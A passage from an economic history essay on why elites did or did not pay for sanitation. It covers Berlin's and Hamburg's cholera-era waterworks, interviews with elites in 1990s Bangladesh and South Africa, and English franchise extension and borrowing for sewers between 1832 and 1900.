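The landless group is very mixed, however. Along with factory owners, it includes lawyers, judges, professors and teachers, who had no machines to leave idle. These men may have supported sewers because they lived in towns and feared for their families, or because they read the sanitary journals. Krieger also had to use county and national politicians as a stand-in for town councillors, because no full list of councillors exists. The crowded workplaces are good evidence that profits mattered, but they don't show how many councillors were thinking about profits when they voted.

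### Berlin's unwanted tap water

Repeated cholera outbreaks killed almost 19,000 people in Berlin between 1831 and 1873. The city also had wealthy residents and some of the best medical experts in Europe. Yet Kappner (2019), in *"Cholera Forcing" and the Urban Water Infrastructure*, concluded that the connection between cholera and reform was weak and ambiguous.

In the 1850s people wanted piped water for Berlin to make the city look better, and disease had little to do with it. The city council was unwilling to pay. An agency of the Prussian state bypassed the council and signed a contract with a private consortium, and the waterworks opened in 1856. Ten years later, pipes reached only 40 per cent of the city's building plots, and they did not reach all of them until the 1890s.

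Kappner (2020) gives several reasons for the delay. Above all, people did not understand how cholera spread. The public also showed little demand for tap water, the authorities quarrelled over who was responsible and who should pay, and nobody had good incentives to extend the network quickly.

This ignorance may have made matters worse. Berlin had no proper sewers to carry away the water now piped into houses, so the city's waste still went into cesspools that leaked into nearby wells. Kappner thinks the new supply may therefore have contributed to cholera's return in 1866. London had made a similar mistake when it emptied its cesspools into the Thames.

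Miasma theory had at least helped the case for sewers in London, but in Berlin people on every side used it to support their arguments. Some feared that sewers would carry dangerous gases under the streets and into houses. Others wanted carts to take the waste away, or thought that the river would clean itself. Health officials collected more and more figures on where people had died, but well into the 1880s they had neither the theory nor the statistical methods to learn much from them.

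Kappner suggests that Berlin was typical, because a leading political and scientific centre should have been better informed than most places. This argument is fairly convincing for medical knowledge but less so for politics, since a small town where a few employers controlled the council may have reached a decision much more easily.

### One city and an average

Kappner wrote the Berlin study and, with one co-author, the study that found the effect across 2,500 towns. Both findings can be true, partly because they are about different things. Berlin already had a waterworks when the epidemic of 1866 began, so its case can't show whether that epidemic made towns more likely to open one. The larger study also counts openings, whereas much of Berlin's delay came afterwards, as the pipes spread slowly through the city.

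If four in five of the waterworks in affected towns would have been built even without cholera, a historian who reads the council minutes of one of those towns will usually find that cholera was not decisive. Pichler-Baumgartner came to a similar conclusion about the Austrian city of Linz in *The Overrated Effect of Cholera and Typhoid Fever on Sanitary Reform* (2017). Such findings could all be right without contradicting an average increase of 35 per cent, so long as they do not claim that cholera made no difference anywhere.

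*Cholera forcing*, by the historian Christopher Hamlin (2009), is the best-known criticism of the belief that epidemics brought clean water. The phrase comes from "technology forcing", in which outside pressure suddenly makes possible something that had seemed impossible. Hamlin argues that this account of cholera is too simple and neglects industrialisation. He emphasises the financial, political and administrative arrangements behind water supplies. Hamburg, for example, began its modern water system after a great fire in 1842. In Rhenish Prussian towns, industry's need for water and the cost to the typical voter mattered much more than disease, according to research by John Brown that Gallardo-Albarrán summarises.

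The newer evidence weakens Hamlin's criticism less than one might expect. Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner found that cholera led to building mainly where industry and commerce were strong, so they too give industrialisation a large role. They differ from Brown over why industrialists wanted waterworks. Brown's explanation is that manufacturers needed water for their factories, while theirs is that manufacturers needed their workers to survive, though many must have needed both.

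The elites in these towns got less protection than they may have hoped for. Gallardo-Albarrán studied 99 German cities between 1877 and 1913 and found that death rates fell by only about 3 per cent once a waterworks opened. That is about 6 per cent of the total decline in mortality over the period, and probably an overestimate, because many cities built sewers soon afterwards. These years came after the great cholera epidemics, so the figure is weak evidence of how well waterworks would have protected a city against another one.

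A harder problem for the labour-loss explanation is that it needs employers who expected a waterworks to prevent future epidemics, and Berlin's experts could not agree on whether it would. Nobody could be sure of d, the term in the test for how much the programme reduces the risk. An employer in a small town may not have needed to settle the question. Pipes would also help to put out fires and would bring running water to his house, so he may already have been half persuaded, and an epidemic that killed some of his best workers could have been enough to change his vote.

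## Elites who felt safe in Hamburg, Bangladesh and South Africa

By 1890 almost every building in Hamburg had piped water, even if only from a tap in the yard. The water came unfiltered from the Elbe, and in August 1892 it carried cholera to every part of the city. According to the exhibition text *Cholera in Hamburg*, the epidemic killed 8,605 people in a few weeks, as many as all the city's earlier cholera epidemics put together.

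Industrialists in other German towns seem to have paid for waterworks partly because they feared losing their workers. Hamburg's merchants, however, had a reason to deny that cholera was coming, because they were afraid of losing trade. Most later accounts rely on Richard Evans's *Death in Hamburg* (1987).

### A city run by merchants

Hamburg governed itself as a city-state within the German Empire. A review of Evans's book in The New York Review of Books describes a Senate of eighteen men who served for life, drawn from the wealthiest merchants, bankers and lawyers. They shared power with a Citizens' Assembly of 160 members, elected only by property owners, holders of civic posts, and taxpayers who could afford a substantial citizen's fee. The elite in this case were the senators and these voters.

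Unpaid committees of prominent citizens did most of the senior administrative work, usually without technical advisers. They disliked spending money and compelling people. When doctors pressed for compulsory smallpox vaccination in 1871, the Assembly refused, citing personal freedom. Later that year soldiers returning from the war with France brought smallpox back, and it killed 4,053 people in Hamburg.

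Nearly everyone in Hamburg politics, including the local Social Democrats, agreed that the government's main job was to promote trade.

### Seventeen years of debate

The British engineer William Lindley planned Hamburg's waterworks in the 1840s. Reincke, in *Die Cholera in Hamburg und ihre Beziehungen zum Wasser*, explains that Lindley put the intake upstream, where the river seemed free of the city's waste. Lindley also asked for sand filters but did not get them, according to Sobottka, of the foundation that looks after the old filtration works.

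The intake site became less safe over time. New sewers emptied more waste into the Elbe. A channel cut through a river island, finished in 1879, let the tide run further upstream, and port building from 1883 brought ships and their filth closer to the intake. As the city used more water, the water spent less time in the basins where dirt was meant to settle. Hamburg's rulers once had fairly good reason to trust their water, and they kept trusting it despite these changes.

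Reincke's history of the water supply also shows how the rich lost a private protection. In 1831 well-off households bought water from wells outside the centre, while most people drank from the river and the canals. Once the mains reached everyone, rich and poor drank the same water from the Elbe.

Hamburg discussed a new water and sewage system for seventeen years after an epidemic in 1873, while giving priority to new port facilities and a grand town hall. It approved water filters in 1890 but had not finished them when cholera returned.

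Many of the city's doctors accepted a version of miasma theory taught by the Munich hygienist Max von Pettenkofer. He held that cholera came from local conditions of soil and air, and that quarantine and boiling the water were useless once an epidemic had begun. Robert Koch, who later advised the imperial government on the epidemic, identified the cholera bacterium in 1883. Hamburg was slow to accept his discovery, which implied the kind of official controls it feared. Pettenkofer's theory reassured a government that did not want to interrupt trade.

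Evans argues that medical ideas have social roots, and that a theory that left health to prudent individuals came naturally to Hamburg, which left most other things to them too. Porter, in *Disease and the Marketplace*, stresses that Evans does not accuse the city's doctors of clinging to this discredited theory out of crude self-interest. People can sincerely hold a belief that suits them, and they have little incentive to check it.

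Yet miasma theory cannot by itself explain Hamburg's delay in filtering its water. The neighbouring Prussian town of Altona had filtered its water since 1859, long before anyone had identified the bacterium, though it had a more obvious reason to do so because it drew its water from below both cities' sewers. People who believed in miasma could also favour clean water because they thought dirty water fouled the soil. Koch made this point in *Wasserfiltration und Cholera* in 1893, observing that people could disagree about why filtration worked and still agree to filter. The cost, the slow committees and the other building projects probably mattered at least as much as the theory.

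### Nine days in August

The first victim, a labourer who cleaned sewer outlets in the harbour, died on 15 August 1892. Doctors hesitated to diagnose cholera and came under pressure not to. Within a week more than 200 people had died, but the Senate published a figure of 20. Emigrant ships were still leaving for New York with clean bills of health.

The Senate did not meet to discuss the outbreak until 24 August, and even then its members seemed more worried about quarantines in foreign ports than about the city. Reincke quotes a doctor's report of similar reluctance in 1831, before the first acknowledged outbreak, when nobody who saw a suspicious case wanted to call it Asiatic cholera because of the consequences.

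An invented example shows why the merchants might have preferred silence. Suppose announcing the disease at once would stop the epidemic but cost the merchants 10 million marks in lost trade, while an uncontrolled epidemic would cost them 40 million and the rest of the population 60 million. If the merchants cared only about trade, they would keep quiet as long as they put the chance of an epidemic below 25 per cent. For the city as a whole, an announcement would be worthwhile at any chance above 10 per cent. Between 10 and 25 per cent, silence would benefit the merchants at everyone else's expense.

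This reasoning cannot excuse them for long, because the chance of an epidemic rose with every death. If the senators were still making this calculation by 20 August, when the city had 115 people ill and 36 dead, they were making it badly.

Koch arrived from Berlin on 24 August to a frosty reception. Two days later the city put up posters warning people not to use unboiled tap water, and carts began to distribute free boiled water. Large breweries also gave away clean water from their deep wells. But it was too late to contain the disease, and on 30 August alone 484 people died.

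### Who died, and who lost money

Hamburg, Altona and the smaller town of Wandsbek formed almost a single city but had separate water supplies. *History of Sanitation* gives the following figures for the epidemic.

| Town | Water supply | Population | Deaths | Deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | Elbe, unfiltered | 640,000 | 8,605 | 134 |
| Altona | Elbe, filtered | 143,000 | 328 | 23 |
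| Wandsbek | Lake, filtered | 20,000 | 43 | 22 |

At Altona's death rate, Hamburg would have lost about 1,470 people, some 7,100 fewer than it did. (Some accounts put Hamburg's losses higher, at nearly 10,000 out of 600,000.) The comparison understates what filters could do, because Koch attributed at least 400 of Altona's roughly 500 cases to Hamburg, the harbour or contact with people infected there.

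He found the clearest evidence along a street that formed the border between Hamburg and Altona. Only the Hamburg side had cholera, although the soil, sewers and inhabitants were alike on both sides. One crowded block of workers' housing on the Hamburg side took its water from Altona, and all 345 of its residents stayed healthy.

A city that paid for sand filters but ran them carelessly might still have had an epidemic. In a sand filter, a layer of mud that settles on the sand does most of the cleaning, and bacteria get through if the water sinks too fast or something disturbs the mud. Koch credited Altona's escape to a careful manager who never let the water sink by more than 100 millimetres an hour.

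In Hamburg, only 49 of the dead had annual incomes of 10,000 marks or more. Few people earned that much, so the count alone does not show their risk, but *Cholera in Hamburg* reports that it was extremely low. Rich households avoided raw fruit and had their servants boil all their water and disinfect the house daily. Poor families often could not afford the fuel to boil water, and some bought fruit for the first time because fear of infection had made it cheap. On 22 August, the city's railway counters sold 8,000 more tickets than usual.

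So the merchants were fairly well protected against illness, but their businesses were much less protected. The senators had kept quiet to avoid a stoppage of trade, but trading partners still quarantined ships from the Elbe, and most of the restrictions still applied at the end of the year. The HAPAG shipping line cut wages, and by January 1893 the shipbuilder Blohm & Voss had reduced its workforce from 3,000 to 700.

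### Reform under pressure

The city hurried to finish the filters and had them working by May 1893. It also improved the sewers and founded a Hygienic Institute to test water and food. Hackmann recounts in *The cholera epidemic of 1892 and its impact on modernising public health* that two years after the epidemic, the Senate and the Assembly decided to reorganise nursing in the state hospitals.

The epidemic therefore sped up the building of the filters but was not the original reason for them. The city owned the waterworks, so the money must have come from taxes, borrowing or water charges, and it is unclear how much the merchants themselves paid. Emergency relief was funded separately. In September 1892, the Waikato Times' *The Cholera* reported large public donations and a government vote of half a million marks, which was less than one mark per inhabitant.

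Berlin pushed for much wider health reforms and got only some of them. Koch had helped by embarrassing the city when he said, after walking through the slums near the harbour, that he forgot he was in Europe. In Evans's view, no other remark did more to discredit Hamburg's government. A law of 1896 abolished the citizen's fee, but an income requirement still kept the poorer workers from voting. The law also created a professional civil service, which tended to strengthen the Senate.

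The American broadcaster NPR claimed in *What Hamburg's Missteps In 1892 Cholera Outbreak Can Teach Us About COVID-19* (2020) that angry voters removed the merchants within a year. This is hard to reconcile with a Senate whose members served for life, and Evans himself concluded that the commercial elite kept its power and even increased it. Hamburg is better evidence that a disaster and an embarrassed national government can force an elite to finish a public work than that voters can punish the elite for the delay.

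### A hundred interviews in each country

A century later, Hossain and colleagues asked whether the fears that had moved some European elites still had the same effect. Between November 1997 and April 1998, they interviewed about 100 members of the national elite each in Bangladesh and South Africa. They chose people who could influence events or public debate, including politicians, generals, officials, business leaders, editors and religious figures.

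In Bangladesh, 72 per cent of elite respondents estimated that more than half the population was poor, but almost none thought this poverty endangered them. Only 26 per cent linked poor rural migrants to more crime, and they tended to add that the offences were minor or committed out of desperation. Almost half saw no connection. They blamed serious crime on gangs from more comfortable backgrounds, often with friends in politics or the police.

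Nobody interviewed in Bangladesh or South Africa raised disease as a threat until asked about it. The question surprised the South Africans. The Bangladeshis worried more about heart disease, and when asked about tuberculosis and poor living conditions, they all blamed smoking.

South African elites feared crime, and white South Africans talked about it constantly. Some thought tackling poverty might help, but they meant jobs for young men in the townships and paid little attention to the much poorer countryside. Others blamed criminal syndicates and a breakdown of law and order. Few expected a revolt, because many believed the great upheaval had already happened and that democracy now kept discontent in check. The main exception was the leaders of the governing African National Congress, who saw rich and poor as dependent on each other but disagreed about what to do.

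### Doctors, guards and distance

Interviewees who could afford it had private medical care, and some could travel abroad for treatment. Wealthy white South Africans also had fortified houses, alarms and security guards. These purchases reduced their risk and may also have changed how they thought about it, because someone who hires a guard to prevent burglary has less reason to ask why people become burglars.

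Physical distance only partly explains why elites felt safe. Most South African elites lived where they never saw the poor, but in Dhaka poor people slept on the streets of the best districts and the elite there felt just as safe. A more general reason may be how elites made their money. Hossain and colleagues point out that Charles Booth's readers in Victorian London included many industrial employers, whereas elites in developing countries in the 1990s more often made their money from government, trade or banking. They employed relatively few poor people, so a sick labourer cost them little. *Mutual Interdependence between Elites and the Poor* similarly traces the British and American welfare states to how far elites and the poor depended on one another.

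Many interviewees also doubted that paying would achieve anything. Half of the Bangladeshis could not say whether they wanted higher taxes to help the poor, because they thought the government was unlikely to collect the money or spend it as promised. Many South Africans expected corruption to ruin any programme, and most felt that they already paid too much tax. In terms of the test in the first section, these people estimated both their own loss and the effect of the programme (d) as close to zero. A frightening epidemic might have raised their estimate of their own loss without changing their estimate of the programme's effect.

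### Bleach and dismissals in Brazil

A frightened elite may protect itself privately, as happened during the 1993 cholera outbreak in north-east Brazil. Hossain and colleagues quote Nations and Monte (1996), who describe how private schools drilled pupils in hand-washing, five-star hotels washed vegetables in bleach, and residents of beachfront apartments disinfected their private wells. Wealthy families quietly dismissed maids, cooks and nannies who lived in infected districts, and forbade their children to play with poorer ones.

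The families protected themselves partly by dismissing servants, and a dismissed nanny went back to the infected district without a wage. In Hamburg, rich households had kept their servants to boil the water. Neither response dealt with the source of the infection. The description covers only private precautions, so it cannot show whether the same families would have refused to pay for public ones. But it is a good example of fear leading to separation, and the families could take these precautions within days, far sooner than anyone could build a sewer.

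### What people tell interviewers

A hundred interviews are enough to show that an attitude is common in a small elite, but they are weak evidence of what its members would pay. A general may speak generously about the poor to a visiting researcher and then oppose a tax. The samples were also not random, so the figure of 26 per cent, about two dozen people, is not a reliable estimate of the exact share in the elite as a whole. And the team asked about threats that came from poverty, which could miss people who fear burglars and might willingly fund the police but don't blame the poor for burglary.

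Hossain and colleagues warn that generalising is risky, and later work supports them. *Elite perceptions of poverty and inequality*, edited by Moore and Reis, found major differences between countries in how national elites understood poverty.

The Covid-19 pandemic would be a natural test, because it frightened elites everywhere at the same time. Evans discussed it with NPR in 2020 and said that in almost every epidemic governments first deny having the disease or insist that it is mild. The Norway-based historian Christoph Gradmann added that health services need money and political support before an epidemic begins. Their comparisons of what governments do fit the Senate's behaviour in 1892, but they are not evidence of what wealthy people believed about their own risk in 2020 or were willing to pay to reduce it.

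### Three reasons not to pay

These cases contain three obstacles that can look the same from outside, since in each the elite doesn't pay.

One reason some elites felt safe is that they really were better protected. Hamburg's rich households mostly survived the epidemic, and a Bangladeshi minister with a private doctor was probably much safer than a street trader. Better information would not make such people more willing to pay for shared protection, and might confirm that they were right to feel safe.

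Elites can also wrongly believe that they are protected. Hamburg's merchants trusted a water intake that river works had made dangerous, and the elites of the 1990s may have underestimated drug-resistant tuberculosis and malaria, although the World Health Organisation was already warning about them. Evidence can help in such cases, but only if it reaches people before the disaster and they believe it applies to them.

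The last obstacle is that elites can have an interest in denying the cause. Hamburg's senators received warnings from Berlin all summer, but if they had acted on them they would have lost trade at once, while the epidemic was only a possibility. More warnings do little to move an elite in this position. It took an outsider who did not share the merchants' losses to overrule them, and Koch could do so because the imperial and Prussian authorities backed him.

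Real cases mix these obstacles. The same senator could be safe at home, wrong about the water supply and afraid of a quarantine.

### When fear does not work

Hossain and colleagues concluded that fear was a poor way to persuade the elites they studied, and recommended moral appeals combined with gains that rich and poor would share. In *Elite Perceptions of Poverty*, Hossain and Moore (1999) note that fear can also lead to repression of the poor, but that the Bangladeshi elite showed little such fear.

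Moral appeals had some basis in Bangladesh. Its elite shared a language, a religion and many customs with the poor, and felt obliged to help relatives, servants and people from their home villages. Elites who took foreign holidays and had children in American schools were also open to the charge of abandoning their country. Hossain and colleagues thought that campaigners should talk about particular groups, such as deserted mothers or old people with no surviving children. Telling a Bangladeshi official that 57 per cent of the population lives on less than a dollar a day mostly suggests that the problem is too big to solve.

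The most promising shared gain was education. Most interviewees valued economic growth above direct help for the poor, and many saw schooling as the best remedy for poverty. Campaigners could present schools as an investment in the national economy, then argue for school meals or allowances for destitute mothers because hungry children learn little. Women's organisations in the United States made a similar case in the early twentieth century, winning public money for poor families by arguing that the country's democratic future depended on how its children grew up. According to *Arguing for the poor*, a later working paper, elites are also more likely to act on such interests when they help to design the policy.

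The evidence for this advice is weaker than the evidence that fear had faded. The interviewees said they liked education, but nobody asked them to pay for it, and in Bangladesh almost none supported publicly funded safety nets. In Brazil most sections of the elite favoured land reform, but by then much of the elite's wealth was in banks, industry and urban property, so for many of them the reform would have taken other people's land.

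## English towns, the vote and the cost of sanitation, 1832 to 1900

Britain's rulers in 1831 were much more worried about revolt than the South Africans interviewed in the 1990s, few of whom expected the poor to rise up. Farm labourers had burned ricks and smashed threshing machines the previous autumn and winter, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he wanted electoral reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The Reform Act of 1832 gave more men the vote, as did further Acts in 1867 and 1884.

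British towns also began to spend heavily on water and sewers in this period. Parliament left each town to tax itself for its drains, and many of the people who would have to pay the tax voted against it. The spending therefore cannot be explained simply by a frightened elite sharing power and new voters then making it pay for public health. Two elites were involved, the men who controlled Parliament and the richest townspeople. The latter were mainly large manufacturers, merchants and professional men, who competed with smaller ratepayers for control of the town councils.

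### Why a single concession would not be enough

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich gave the poor the vote because the poor would not have believed a promise to keep paying them to stay quiet, knowing that the rich could stop once the danger had passed. Being able to stop would have made payments cheaper for the rich than giving the vote to people likely to tax them.

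An invented example that follows their model shows why. Suppose a country has 80 poor people with an income of 10 each and 20 rich people with 60 each. The government can tax incomes at up to 30 per cent, because people would move their work out of its reach at higher rates, and shares the revenue equally among everyone. At 30 per cent, a poor person pays 3, receives 6 and ends up with 13, while a rich person ends up with 48. A revolution would destroy 52 per cent of the country's income and divide the rest among the poor, leaving them with 12 each and the rich with nothing.

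The poor would get 12 a year by revolting and 10 if nothing changes, so without a tax they will revolt. A permanent tax would give them 13 and prevent the revolt. But suppose they can threaten revolution in only about one year out of five, perhaps during a slump, and the rich will cancel the tax in all the other years. If the poor value income a year away at nine-tenths of income today, their income with the occasional tax is worth as much to them as a steady 10.84 a year. That is less than 12, so they revolt even though the rich are offering the highest tax they can.

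Giving the poor the vote solves this problem. The poor are the majority, so they can keep the tax at 30 per cent in quiet years as well. Each rich person loses 12 a year, but a revolution would have cost them 60.

The model also implies that a more frequent threat of revolution can make the vote less necessary. If the poor in this example could threaten revolution in more than about 63 per cent of years, they would accept the tax without the vote, because they would expect it to return often enough. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state without democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote despite having weaker labour movements. The difficulty of making believable promises is also central to their later work. The background paper for the 2024 economics prize (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences,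 2024) used it to explain why harmful institutions persist.

The model treats all rich people as a single player, so it leaves out free riding within the elite. This is a reasonable simplification for an Act of Parliament, which binds everyone. The model also assumes that the government could already collect the tax, which is less reasonable. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* objects that states lacked the means for redistributive taxation before they widened the vote, and that a ruling elite may have had good reason not to create them. If so, a temporary tax on the rich was not really available as an alternative to reform.

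### Reform as a cure for favours

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that part of the elite wanted a larger electorate because politicians would then compete by offering public goods instead of favours such as jobs, pensions and contracts. This explanation does not depend on a threat from the poor. Their main example is sanitation, which the growing towns badly needed.

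Whether a politician does better by offering sanitation or private favours depends on how many people he must please to win. Suppose 100 people can vote and the winner has a budget of 120 to spend. A politician could offer to clean up the town, which would be worth 1.5 to every voter. A rival could instead offer to divide the money among 51 voters, who would get about 2.35 each and vote for him. The rival would win, although the average voter would get only 1.2. If 200 people can vote, the rival must divide the same budget among 101 voters, who would get about 1.19 each. Cleaning up the town would still be worth 1.5 to every voter, so the politician who offered it would win.

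An elite voter who doesn't know which candidate's friends will get the favours should want the larger electorate, because it raises that voter's expected benefit from 1.2 to 1.5. An elite voter who is sure of a place among the 51 should oppose it. The theory therefore predicts a quarrel within the elite, which fits the bitter debates over reform better than the idea that the rich conceded as a group.

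In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite gives up income to avoid losing everything, whereas in Lizzeri and Persico's, the elite members who support reform expect to be better off and would want it even if the poor were content.

### The riots and the reformers

The labourers' revolt of 1830–31 is the best-known test of whether fear mattered. The Swing riots, named after the mythical Captain Swing whose signature appeared on threatening letters, broke out in some districts but not others. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies between the elections of 1830 and 1831. They compared these counts with the share of each constituency's seats won by supporters of reform in 1831. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more reformers.

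This is good evidence because the voters of 1831 were a small minority who would lose influence under reform. But riots may have broken out where people of all classes were already discontented, and voters there might have chosen reformers anyway. Comparing places also leaves out the fear that newspapers spread across the whole country.

Later reforms seem to have followed a similar pattern. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that Lord John Russell failed several times to extend the vote in the 1850s, when the House of Commons saw no need for it. By 1867 a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park had changed the mood, and Parliament passed an Act that gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency.

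However, the Act of 1832 fits the promise theory badly. It increased the electorate to 813,000 but left some 23 million people without a vote. The labourers who had burned the ricks gained nothing from it. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that, in their model, a reform would have no value as a promise if it left the poor in a minority. The historian Frank Darvall, whom they quote, thought that the government meant to prevent revolution by giving the middle classes the vote. That would also have been a response to fear, but it would have left the poor with fewer allies and no guarantee of redistribution.

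The rioters wanted something, so higher wages might stop them, and the government could also try force. The courts hanged some of the Swing rioters and transported hundreds to Australia. Bargaining and threats don't work against cholera, so the elite must pay for measures that reduce infection, which may do nothing for wages.

A water filter also works whether or not the poor trust the people who paid for it, unlike a concession to rioters, which works only if they believe it will last. So evidence that fear of revolt led an elite to share power does not show that fear of disease would lead it to pay for drains.

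### Forty years with little to show

If reform turned politicians towards public goods, it did so slowly. Many English towns had a lower life expectancy in 1871 than in 1821, even though real wages had risen. An Act of 1848 allowed towns to set up health boards and borrow for sanitary works, but many did little with these powers until the 1870s. Lizzeri and Persico could reply that candidates still won elections by offering favours. 123 constituencies had fewer than 1,000 voters after 1832, and Parliament did not introduce the secret ballot until 1872.

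Sanitary spending rose after the second extension of the vote. In *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise in England*, Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2008) found that spending per head on water, sewers, paving and similar works more than doubled during the 1870s in a sample of about 75 towns. But Parliament also made sanitary provision compulsory in 1872 and 1875 and lent towns money at low interest rates, so it is hard to credit the new voters alone.

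Even then, many councils held back, and by 1885 only 40 per cent of towns had borrowed for water supply and 64 per cent for sewers. Britain was still well ahead of its neighbours. Gallardo-Albarrán reports that about 95 per cent of English and Welsh towns with more than 10,000 people had waterworks by around 1880, when most of the larger German towns still had none. The borrowing figures are lower partly because private companies supplied water to many English towns, and partly because the figures include very small places.

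Investment rose most after 1890. Annual loans to town councils grew from £4 million in 1887 to £18 million in 1903. Most of the extensions of the vote had already happened by 1890.

### Shopkeepers against sewers

Town councils, not Parliament, decided on most of this spending, and they had their own voting rules. Under an Act of 1835, a male householder could vote if he had occupied his property and paid rates on it for two and a half years. This excluded many people, because poor families moved often or shared houses, and many tenants paid their rates through the landlord, which left their right to vote unclear. Aidt and colleagues found that 29 per cent of adult men were on the municipal register in the average town in 1852. In 1865 the share ranged from 11 to 82 per cent across towns. National reforms, beginning in 1869, raised the average to nearly 65 per cent by 1884.

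Voters also paid for most of what their town spent. Grants from central government never exceeded 5 per cent of a typical town's budget, and most of the rest came from rates on property. These fell heavily on shopkeepers and owners of small workshops, who needed a lot of space relative to their profits. Suppose a shopkeeper earns £100 a year from premises worth £40 a year in rent, and a manufacturer earns £2,000 from premises worth £300. A new sewer rate of one shilling in the pound costs the shopkeeper £2, or 2 per cent of his income, and the manufacturer £15, or 0.75 per cent of his.

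The manufacturer also had more to gain because, like his German counterparts, he wanted both piped water and healthy workers. Historians of these councils describe a struggle between "sanitarists", often wealthy men who wanted public works, and "economists", who wanted low rates and spoke for shopkeepers, small landlords and minor manufacturers. In 1878 a parliamentary committee complained that the smaller urban voters did not use their power "upon very enlightened principles". It thought sanitary improvement would soon stop in many towns if nothing balanced their influence.

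The committee was perhaps unfair to them. A shopkeeper who voted against a sewer could have understood its benefits and still found his share of the cost too high.

### Two studies that disagree

Aidt and colleagues asked whether giving the vote to these smaller ratepayers reduced spending. In their model, a wider vote raises spending by adding taxpayers, which makes public works cheaper for each of them, and lowers it by giving power to people who benefit less from the works. If a town has 10 wealthy capitalists and 30 middle-class ones, giving the middle class the vote quadruples the number of taxpayers. Spending then falls only if each wealthy capitalist owns more than four times as much capital as each middle-class one.

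In the model, spending rises again once workers can vote. Workers want the improvements but cannot afford to sit on the council, since councillors were unpaid and met during working hours, so they help to elect the wealthy sanitarists.

The town accounts of 1868, 1871 and 1886 seemed to support this. As the vote widened, spending fell until about 40 per cent of men could vote, then rose.

Chapman, in *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, found almost the reverse. Using annual accounts from 150 towns between 1867 and 1900, he concluded that spending rose until about half of adult men could vote, then fell as more men gained the vote. In the towns with the widest electorates, tax receipts per head were below their peak by up to about 15 per cent of the typical town's receipts, and spending per head was below its peak by up to 25 per cent of the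 typical town's spending.

Both studies find that a wider vote could reduce sanitary spending, but Aidt and colleagues attribute this to middle-class voters and Chapman to poor ones. For the later part of the century, when nearly two-thirds of men could vote in the average town, Aidt and colleagues would expect a further extension of the vote to increase spending, while Chapman would expect it to reduce spending.

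Chapman's result looks stronger because he used more towns and many more years of data. When he repeated the earlier analysis, he traced the difference between the results to the size of the dataset. Aidt and colleagues also describe a group of 21 towns in which those with a middling electorate spent the most in 1871. This fits Chapman's curve better than theirs, although it may be a mistake in their wording.

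He also looked separately at the national reforms of 1869 to 1878, which no single town controlled. Taxes and spending grew more slowly in towns where these reforms added poor voters than in other towns. Chapman (2018), in *Democratic Reform and Opposition to Government Expenditure*, examined an 1894 reform that gave each household one vote and made the ballot secret. This reform also lowered spending on public works, most of all in towns that middle-class voters had previously controlled.

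Poor people voted against clean water even though they were the most likely to die without it. The test in the first section cannot explain this well, because it treats a pound as worth the same to everyone. A family short of food may reasonably prefer to keep a few shillings a year, even if the sewer would save it more in the long run. Landlords could also pass the rates on to tenants through higher rents.

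These findings count against the idea that new voters' demands led to sanitary reform. They are less of a problem for Acemoglu and Robinson than they first appear, because town councils had no legal power to provide schools or welfare. A labourer could oppose a sewer rate in his own town and still want Parliament to tax the rich. Chapman suggests that some conservative politicians may even have welcomed poor voters as allies against higher spending. He gives the example of Benjamin Disraeli, the minister who had found the money for London's sewers and who supported the Reform Act of 1867.

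### The price of a loan

A council that had won the argument over rates still had to raise the money. Waterworks and sewers cost far more than a town could collect in one year, so nearly all towns borrowed. In 1887 the tenth of towns with the cheapest loans paid 3.5 per cent interest or less, while the tenth with the most expensive paid at least 4.7 per cent. On a loan of £10,000 repaid in equal instalments over thirty years, ratepayers would pay about £544 a year at 3.5 per cent and £628 at 4.7 per cent, almost 16 per cent more.

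Large towns could afford their own Acts of Parliament, which let them issue bonds that investors could trade. Smaller towns relied more on ordinary mortgages, which were harder to sell, or on the Public Works Loan Board, a government lender. An 1890 law let any urban council apply to issue bonds without its own Act. Interest rates were also falling across the country, and the average town's rate dropped from 4.0 per cent to 3.4 per cent by the end of the century.

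In *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales*, Chapman studied the accounts of more than 800 town councils from 1887 to 1903. Towns invested less in years when they paid higher interest, even after he allowed for their wealth, size and other lasting differences. He found no such link for spending on the daily running of their works, which they did not pay for with loans. This suggests that high interest was not simply a sign of a council that disliked sanitation.

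Chapman tested whether lower interest rates caused the extra investment by comparing towns that had borrowed from the Public Works Loan Board before 1887 with towns that had not. The earlier borrowers benefited less when interest rates fell. They struggled to replace their old loans with cheaper ones, and private lenders feared that the government would have first claim on local tax revenue if a town ran out of money. These towns then invested less than the others. The comparison assumes that they had not turned to the Board because of some weakness that would have held back their later investment anyway. Chapman accounted for their size, tax base and earlier debts, which makes such a weakness a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

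Chapman estimates that falling interest rates explain about 13 per cent of all sanitary investment between 1887 and 1903. The effect was larger in towns with fewer than 10,000 people, where falling rates account for 22 per cent of the sanitary debt outstanding in 1903. He uses this debt as a measure of how much the towns had built.

The investment also seems to have saved lives. Chapman compared infant deaths in the early 1880s and after 1904, using the summer months, when waterborne diseases were at their worst. In a simple comparison, the typical town's investment was associated with a fall of about 5 per cent in infant mortality. This may understate the effect, since towns with many deaths had more reason to build. When he looked only at investment prompted by cheaper loans, the implied fall was about 20 per cent, though much less certain. When he also accounted for towns' wealth and other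 revenue, the data were compatible with no effect.

Ratepayers in many towns refused to pay for sanitary works even though the Public Works Loan Board would lend to any town for them. Unwillingness to pay was a separate obstacle from difficulty in borrowing, but the two were linked because interest was part of the price. A ratepayers' association might fight a sewer that cost £628 a year and accept one that cost £544, even if its members feared disease no more than before. Towns with a smaller tax base also invested less, and no fall in interest rates could fully make up for that.

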